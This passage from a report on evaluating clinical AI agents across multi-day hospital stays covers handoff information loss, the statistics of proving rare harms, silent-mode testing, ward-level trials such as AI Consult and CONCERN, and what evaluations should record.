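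The models recovered the link in at most 1 of 19 cases with either memory system, and in none with the summary. The test result itself was usually kept. More capable models did no better, because the link was no longer in the text they received. By comparison, models that read the full dialogues in the main 600-question version of this test answered correctly 87% to 94% of the time.

Nineteen cases is a small sample, but the result is too lopsided to be due to chance. The summaries were very short, at most 500 tokens for several visits, so a longer handoff note might preserve more. Still, a summary could lose the link between the 80 kg figure and the clinic letter in the same way.

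But models were less likely to decline unanswerable questions when they saw the full dialogue. When the researchers asked about things the dialogue did not mention, models that saw only the last visit correctly declined to answer 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 70% to 91% for models that saw everything. With more history, the models had more material for constructing a plausible but unsupported answer.

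### What happens at a change of shift

Doctors and nurses lose information at handoffs too. The best-known evidence comes from I-PASS, a programme that trained junior doctors at nine North American children's hospitals to hand over information about each patient in a fixed order: the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, a list of things to do, and plans for what might go wrong. The doctor taking over then repeated back the main points.

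Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, compared 10,740 admissions before and after the training. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from 4.7 to 3.3. Other changes at the hospitals could have contributed, but the rate of non-preventable injuries stayed about the same, which makes a general change in the patients a less likely explanation. The figures cover all errors during a stay, including many unrelated to handoffs, and the patients were children. They show how much improving communication can achieve, but they are not a target for an agent on a heart failure ward.

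Research on handoff notes written by language models has mostly looked at one note at a time. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) reviews several such projects. Hartman and colleagues compared AI-written notes from an emergency department with physicians' own and concluded that the AI notes could be useful but needed careful safety evaluation. Genes and colleagues asked emergency staff to review AI summaries, and the staff found omissions and misleading descriptions. A system used in several hospitals saved nurses time on handoff notes, but they had to verify what it wrote.

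*Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) lists the common errors in critical care nursing notes that a Mistral model wrote about heart failure: invented content, omissions, altered numbers, poor organisation and vague descriptions of patients. Further training on notes that experts preferred reduced these errors, though some wrong numbers remained. The model is old, so current ones may make such errors less often.

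Omissions are the hardest of these errors to catch. A reviewer can check each statement in a note against the record, but has to know what should be there to notice that something is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that language-model judges also tend to overlook omissions in AI-written clinical notes.

Nobody appears to have published a test that passes one patient's information through several AI-written handoffs in a row and measures what survives. Such a test matters because losses can compound. If each summary draws only on the one before and keeps a particular fact with probability q, the fact survives five handoffs with probability q⁵.

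| Chance that one summary keeps the fact | Chance that it survives five handoffs |
|---|---|
| 99% | 95% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 59% |

In practice the handoffs would not be independent. A model that treats a fact as important at the first handoff will probably keep it at the next, but it may drop other details, such as where a weight came from, at the first handoff. A real test would therefore need to track different kinds of fact separately, especially corrections, allergies, pending results and reasons for stopping a drug.

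ICU-Evo's six-hourly summaries come closest to such a test. When Shen and colleagues gave Gemini only these summaries and the current half hour of data, it found an acute problem in 73.2% of windows, compared with 45.9% when it had the current half hour alone. The summaries evidently carried useful information forward over days. But ICU-Evo writes each new summary from the latest six hours of data and uses the previous one only as background, so it does not repeatedly rewrite the same text. The study also did not trace individual facts from one summary to the next.

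### Remedies and the evidence for them

Recording when each fact applies has the most direct support. MedCache, Chan and colleagues' memory system, stores each value with the time of the event, the time the result became available, the period for which it is valid, and its source. When the team removed the validity rules, accuracy on questions that combine facts from different times fell from 93.5% to 71.7%. In another test, they added up to 20 outdated laboratory values and 100 irrelevant facts to each record. MedCache's accuracy stayed at 70.8%, while a model reading the full record fell from 41.7% to 33.3%. All the scores in that test are multiples of 1/24, so it may have used as few as 24 questions.

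*ClinTraceBench* supports the same approach for numbers. Models gave the right laboratory value 89% to 92% of the time when they had a table of results arranged by visit, 78% to 84% when they had the full dialogue, and about 36% when they had a summary.

The approach works less well for free text, such as the nurse's comment about the clinic letter. On two sets of questions about clinical notes, a model reading everything answered 75% and 82% correctly, while MedCache answered 63% and 44% correctly. Timestamps alone would not expose the false weight either, because 80 kg was wrong from the start, not outdated. The system would have to detect that a note written overnight cancels a number entered the day before.

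Linking each stored fact to its source entry is sensible, but the benefit is unproven. MedCache and ICU-Evo both include such links, but neither measured their separate effect. In the invented admission, a link would lead a doctor to the nurse's entry of 80 kg on day one, but not to the clinic letter unless somebody had recorded where the number came from.

Good evidence supports structured handoffs between people, and their fixed headings let software check whether a note is complete. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a checker for SBAR, a format that covers the situation, background, assessment and recommendation. One version, a small model trained for the task, detected about 76% of the notes with missing safety information. A general-purpose model without special training did much worse at the overall task. All the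 notes were synthetic, and a complete note can still be wrong. An entry such as "Weight on admission: 80 kg" would pass even if the weight was wrong. The I-PASS step in which the receiver repeats back the main points might be better at catching this kind of error, because a doctor who hears that the patient has gained weight on a diuretic may ask how she was weighed.

An agent can also return to the original record at each handoff instead of relying on the last summary, so that a loss in one summary does not carry over to the next. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *When OpenClaw Meets Hospital*, where the model reads an index of the patient's documents and opens the ones it needs. On questions spanning several episodes of care, this method found 84.6% of the relevant documents, compared with 70.1% for a conventional search. Over all 300 questions the two methods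 found the same share, so the conventional search must have done better on the simpler ones.

Rereading can also miss evidence that an earlier reading found, as happened in the test by Ding and colleagues. A safer design would keep the earlier findings, compare them with the new reading and ask a clinician about any important difference. The comparison could also help the agent notice when its earlier conclusion no longer fits the evidence.

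The agent also has to know when to look again. In one version of *ClinTraceBench*, the researchers added the doctor's sentence after the memory systems had processed the dialogue, so models relying on those memories inevitably missed it every time. Yang, Qiu and colleagues propose a hospital system that would address this by notifying agents whenever a document changes, but they evaluated only its search method. In the invented admission, such a notification at hour 16 would prompt the agent to recalculate the weight trend from 84 kg. The nurse's note would have triggered a notification hours earlier, but it would have helped only if the agent realised that a remark about a letter cast doubt on a number it was already using.

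## How much evidence from real patients is needed, and how to gather it

Suppose the heart failure agent looks after n patients and seriously harms none of them. Its true rate of harm could still be above zero, because the hospital may just have been lucky. If the rate is p per stay and the stays are independent, the chance of n stays without harm is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

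(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100 stays without harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is 3%, so the agent could still be harming one patient in 33. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 stays without harm. If the agent harms one patient, the requirement rises to about 4,700 stays.

Even a good agent can easily fail this test. An agent that harms 1 patient in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 stays without harming anyone. If it harms 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

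### Why more stays on the same ward add little

Patients on one ward share nurses, routines and equipment, so their outcomes tend to resemble each other. A ward that reweighs everyone each morning will catch most wrong weights, while a ward that doesn't may miss most of them. The intra-ward correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if patients on the same ward are no more alike than any others. With m stays per ward, the number of stays needed grows by a factor called the design effect:

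design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The table gives the number of stays that provide as much information as 3,000 independent ones when ρ is 0.01.

| Stays per ward | Design effect | Total stays needed | Wards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.19 | 3,570 | 179 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 5,970 | 60 |
| 500 | 5.99 | 17,970 | 36 |

At this correlation, no ward can provide more information than 100 independent stays, however long the agent runs there. A developer with only a few wards therefore gains more by recruiting more wards than by running the test longer in the same ones. The correlation varies with the outcome and is often smaller for rare events, so hospitals should first estimate it from their own records.

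### Harm that would have happened anyway

Counting stays without serious harm works only if reviewers can tell which harms the agent caused. Otherwise, the hospital needs a comparison group, because patients with heart failure suffer kidney injuries and cardiac arrests without any AI involved. If 1% of stays would include a serious event even without the agent, the hospital will almost never see 3,000 stays in a row without one.

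The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate of serious events without the agent, and p₂ is the rate with it. The value 1.96 limits the trial to a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Serious events without and with the agent | Patients per group | With 100 stays per ward and ρ = 0.01 |
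|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 | 15,400 |
| 1% and 1.1% | 163,000 | 324,000 |

The last row describes an agent that harms one patient in 1,000. Reviewers who recognised every such harm could put an upper limit on the rate with a few thousand stays, but a trial that only counted events would need hundreds of thousands. A hospital can therefore greatly reduce the testing it needs by keeping a full record of what the agent recommended, what staff did and when, so that reviewers can trace the cause of each harm.

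A trial can find no significant rise in harm even when harm has risen. To rule out an unacceptable rise, the trial's team has to state in advance the largest rise it would accept and then test whether the data rule out a rise that large. If the background rate of harm is 1% and the limit is a rise of half a percentage point, the trial needs about 6,200 patients per group before allowing for clustering.

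### What testing alone cannot show

Aviation engineers faced a similar problem long before hospitals did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would need to run it for about 10 billion hours, on average, to see one failure. That is more than a million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

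Hospitals can accept a less demanding target. One serious harm per 1,000 three-day stays is about 1.4 per 100,000 hours, which is within the range Butler and Finelli call "moderate reliability". One harm per million stays would fall in the range they consider impractical to test, and demonstrating it would take 3 million stays without a serious harm. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Measuring a clinical agent's reliability also looks feasible if the target is modest.

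Butler and Finelli also make an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If the flight system needed only one decision a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would drop to 1.3 years. An agent that makes a decision every half hour is slow by this standard. But testers can speed up its testing only with replayed or simulated patients, because a real patient's 72-hour stay takes 72 hours. They also have to judge whether each decision was right, which can take longer than the agent took to make it.

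Both calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant. Butler and Finelli note that if it changes during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time. Therefore, 3,000 stays without a failure would provide little evidence about a clinical agent's reliability on day five if most of those stays ended within two days.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much confidence a clean record should give someone who starts with no knowledge of a system. After a period t₀ without failure, the chance of a further period t without failure is:

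t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 3,000 stays without a serious harm, there is an even chance that the next 3,000 will also have none. A hospital group that treats 30,000 such patients a year would have a 9% chance of a year without a serious harm.

Other evidence, such as good simulation results, can justify starting with more confidence. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining sources of evidence helps, but not dramatically. An observer can end up confident that the failure rate is far below what testing can show only if they were nearly that confident at the start.

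Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, engineers could never assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. In a hospital, testers might show that the agent proposes a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 stay in 1,000, and that a separate check misses fewer than 1 in 10 of those doses. If the two failed independently, a dangerous dose would reach the patient in fewer than 1 stay in 10,000. But they warn that different programs often fail on the same difficult cases.

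### What an update does to the count

Each clean stay is evidence about the version of the agent that handled it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the system. On the strictest view, the count of clean stays must therefore restart from zero after each update.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 heart failure stays a year and the developer replaces the model every three months. Each version then handles about 250 stays. Even if none of them involves harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is 1.2%. Reaching 3,000 harm-free stays before the next update would take 12 such hospitals, or about 24 with the design effect of about 2.

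Resetting the count of stays to zero is too strict if the change is small. The hospital could, for example, count each earlier stay as half a stay, but it would have little basis for choosing a half over a tenth. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

The hospital can measure how often two versions disagree by running the new one silently beside the old. Even if the versions agree in 98% of half-hour windows, they will agree throughout only about 5% of 72-hour stays, assuming their disagreements are independent. Many disagreements may be trivial, so reviewers should focus on those that change a dose or an escalation.

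Developers can preserve more of the old evidence by changing one part at a time and leaving each version in use long enough to build up a record. This works best when the parts interact in simple ways. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large programs, fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

### Silent mode

Silent mode can show how often an agent would alert staff and how its advice compares with the care patients receive, but not whether staff would follow the advice or patients would benefit. Over several days, it has the same weakness as record replay, because the patient's condition reflects the doctors' decisions, not the agent's.

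Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) combined silent and live use in one study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Their tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, randomly gave half its clinicians access to the tool and ran it silently for the others.

At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so the clinicians who could see the warnings were often missing or ignoring them. Penda then made the tool more reliable and coached its clinicians. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% in the silent group. A purely silent test would not have shown the initial problem or the improvement.

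Live use also exposed practical faults. The tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, which earlier testing had not revealed. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so the advice came too late. A full-scale silent run might have detected the slowdown, but Penda found it by watching clinicians at work.

The silent group also included a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat who later died. AI Consult had produced several red warnings during the visit, but the clinician could not see them. Korom and colleagues judged the death potentially preventable. A hospital that runs an agent silently for days should decide in advance who, outside the care team, will read urgent warnings and when they will step in. Each intervention would make the test less silent, but without it the hospital could have warnings that a patient is deteriorating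 and not tell the care team.

### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

The study covered nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing who had used the tool. During the main study period, clinicians with access to the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. When GPT-4.1 graded the same kind of notes, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest that a language-model grader may have favoured notes that a language model had helped to shape. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

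Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that followed patients more closely. The trial assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and the analysis included 9,347 patients. A panel of doctors judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

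Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the data were compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585. Adjusting for this imbalance is sensible, but a result that changes direction when adjusted is weak evidence of benefit.

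Reviewers still rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. A better written record is therefore a poor substitute for a measured improvement in patients' health.

The trial also shows how hard rare harms are to detect. Its planners sized it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They used a design effect of 1.5 for about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of about 0.006 between outcomes of patients with the same clinician. Later calculations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

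Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but later caution that finding no difference in serious events does not establish equal safety. This caution is justified because 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group died or went into hospital, and these numbers are compatible with the tool nearly doubling the odds of death or hospital admission. The tool used GPT-4o, and the team regards the results as "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

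Neither Penda study provides much evidence about handoffs. Korom and colleagues excluded 1,166 visits in which clinicians from both groups saw the patient, mostly because of a shift change. Agweyu and colleagues excluded 306 such visits and another 254 that involved several clinicians from the same group. These exclusions matter little for short visits, but the patient in the invented admission passes through six shifts. A trial of similar admissions would have almost no patients left if it assigned individual clinicians to groups and excluded patients who saw clinicians from both.

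### Randomising whole wards

For longer stays, researchers can assign whole wards instead, so that everyone caring for a patient works under the same conditions. The CONCERN trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, did this with an early-warning system based on nurses' behaviour. Nurses tend to check more often on patients they are worried about, even before vital signs change. The system turns the timing and frequency of these checks into an hourly risk score, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

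The trial covered 74 hospital units in two health systems for a year. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with the system, compared with 0.95% on the others. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. The Becker's Hospital Review article *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports a total of 60,893 hospital encounters and stays that were 11.2% shorter.

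This is good evidence that software monitoring patients throughout their stays can help them, and few AI systems have comparable evidence. The size of the effect is less certain. The raw death rates differ by 42%, while the published reduction in risk is 35.6%, presumably because the researchers adjusted for differences between the units. The trial averaged about 820 encounters per unit. If the correlation within units were 0.01, the 30,000 or so encounters in each group would provide only as much information as 3,300 independent ones, though the correlation for deaths may well be lower.

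The trial also reported a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, but that result deserves less weight because sepsis was not among the planned outcomes summarised in the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. Those outcomes were deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unexpected transfers to intensive care and readmissions within 30 days.

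A live trial includes feedback that silent mode leaves out. A high CONCERN score might prompt nurses to check a patient more often, and the extra checks could raise the next score. The system's effect on patients also depends on how the hospital can respond to a warning. Liu, reviewing the trial for other doctors, advised hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting such a system. A trial on well-staffed wards with free beds may therefore overstate what the same software would achieve elsewhere.

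### Introducing an agent ward by ward

A hospital that intends to use an agent on every ward can still study its effects by introducing it in steps. All wards start without the agent and switch to it at different times, ideally in random order. Researchers compare wards that have switched with those still waiting.

*Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* (Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues, 2016) uses this design because, in a simple before-and-after comparison, the effects of other changes that happened at the same time can be mistaken for effects of the software. For example, if a hospital switched every ward to the software in April, deaths might fall just because winter had ended.

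The groups can be very uneven in size. *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol* describes a stepped introduction in four British hospitals between February 2015 and December 2016. The study included 1,084 admissions with paper charts and 11,718 with the digital system. In a simple comparison, that gives about as much information as 2,000 admissions in each group.

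During a rollout of nearly two years, the developer may also update the agent. The last wards to switch might then never use the original version, and researchers might not be able to separate the effect of the update from changes over time. Researchers also need a rule for patients who are in hospital on the day their ward switches, because those patients receive both kinds of care.

### Monitoring after release

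Routine use can provide far more patients than a trial. Staff at five Johns Hopkins sites used TREWS, a sepsis warning system, in more than 760,000 patient encounters over two years, according to Scientific American. More than 17,000 of these patients developed sepsis, enough to study groups that a trial might barely include. The results suggested that TREWS led to earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths. But patients were not randomly assigned, so those whose doctors responded quickly to the warnings might have done better for other reasons, such as better staffing.

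A comparison group makes such data more useful. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, which alerts staff when patients deteriorate. The study compared 13,649 admissions to general medicine, before and after the alerts began, with 8,470 admissions to specialist wards without alerts. Suppose the death rate fell from 3% to 2% on wards with alerts and from 3% to 2.5% on wards without them. The estimated effect of the alerts would be a reduction of half a percentage point. This method assumes that, without the alerts, death rates would have changed equally on both kinds of ward.

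*Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes a report by Stanford and Harvard researchers that calls for more evidence of this kind. It cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, of which only 5% used real patient data. Monitoring after release can only find harm that has already reached patients, so it works best alongside an earlier trial, to detect rare problems and the effects of updates.

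### How long the systems followed each patient

Researchers can follow a patient for much longer than the AI works on the case. In the randomised trial of AI Consult, follow-up lasted 14 days, but the tool was active only during visits, which had a median length of 11 minutes.

| System | What it produced | Time spent on one patient |
|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, both studies | Advice to a clinician | One visit |
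| CONCERN | A risk score every hour | The whole stay, probably four or five days on average |
| Contactless vital-signs monitoring | Continuous measurements | About five days on average |

The CONCERN figure is an estimate based on a report from AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, that the system shortened the average stay by more than half a day. If that was an 11.2% reduction, the average stay was at least about four and a half days. The last row comes from *Early detection of deteriorating patients in general wards*, a study of 706 patients whose stays ranged from 5 to 617 hours.

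AI Consult used a language model but stopped at the end of a visit. The other two systems ran for days but only produced scores or measurements. The heart failure agent and the agents in ARPA-H's planned trials would choose treatments and then have to deal with the results.

### What a multi-day evaluation should record

DECIDE-AI, an international guideline published in 2022, lists what early clinical studies of AI decision support should report. The list includes the exact version of the system, how staff used it, when and why they disagreed with it, and what errors or harm occurred. It also includes any changes to the system during the study and how the results differed afterwards. A separate guideline, CONSORT-AI, covers randomised trials, and Agweyu and colleagues followed it.

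DECIDE-AI is a good starting point, but it does not specifically cover when in a stay an error happened or how long it lasted. An evaluation of an agent that works for days should include both.

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Whole stays | Everything from the agent's first decision until discharge, transfer or death, including stays with many handoffs |
| Errors by hour and shift | Time since admission and since the last handoff, with early and late errors compared in the same patients |
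| Time to correction | When each error began, when it ended and who or what corrected it |
| Escalations | Those the agent missed, made late or made unnecessarily |
| Nights and weekends | Errors, staffing and the time clinicians took to respond |
| Staff overrides | What staff changed, their reason and whether independent reviewers agreed |
| Updates | The model, instructions and alert settings behind each decision, with results before and after every change |

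Staff will not notice every error, so reviewers should also examine a random sample of decisions, including decisions to do nothing. More than one reviewer should judge each case. In the study by Korom and colleagues, two physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, even after training.

The team can estimate the repair rate directly from time to correction, but only if it includes errors that were still uncorrected at discharge, which an average over corrected errors would leave out.

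Reviewers need a way to identify missed escalations that does not depend on the agent or on an existing warning score. *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* reports observations of 151 occasions when hospital staff called for more help. In about half of them, something other than concern about the patient's early warning score prompted the call. A study that counted only high scores would therefore miss many of the patients who worried staff. Reviewers should also measure delay from the moment the evidence was available, because a count of escalations alone would treat an agent that reports a dangerous potassium level six hours late the same as one that reports it immediately.

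Few patients deteriorate, so measuring how often an agent misses an escalation requires many hospital stays. Usually between 2% and 6% of ward patients die or need intensive care, according to *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System*. If an agent escalates in time for 90% of those patients, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 deteriorating patients, or roughly 2,800 stays if 5% deteriorate. The contactless monitoring study had 33 such patients. If an agent had caught 30 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 98%.

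Nights and weekends make up 64% of the week if the day shift lasts 12 hours. An agent run only while its developers are at work would miss most of the hours it would have to cover, including those when fewer clinicians can answer an escalation. Researchers can include these hours by starting equal numbers of stays on each day of the week and reviewing decisions from every shift.

Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. Staff could be accepting an agent's advice because it is good or because they have stopped checking it, and they could be overriding it because they are catching errors or ignoring good advice. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, reviewers judged about 92% of a sample of red-alert advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of those cases, and reviewers thought their decision to follow it or not was justified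 in 28.4%. Without those reviews, the low rate of full adherence might have looked like careful supervision.

Recording which version was used for each decision also lets the team catch accidental changes. In the same trial, a configuration error temporarily gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult, causing 45 protocol violations. On a ward, a similar mistake could change the agent halfway through a patient's stay. Unless the team had an urgent reason to intervene, it could keep each patient on the same version for the whole stay and use the new version only for new admissions.
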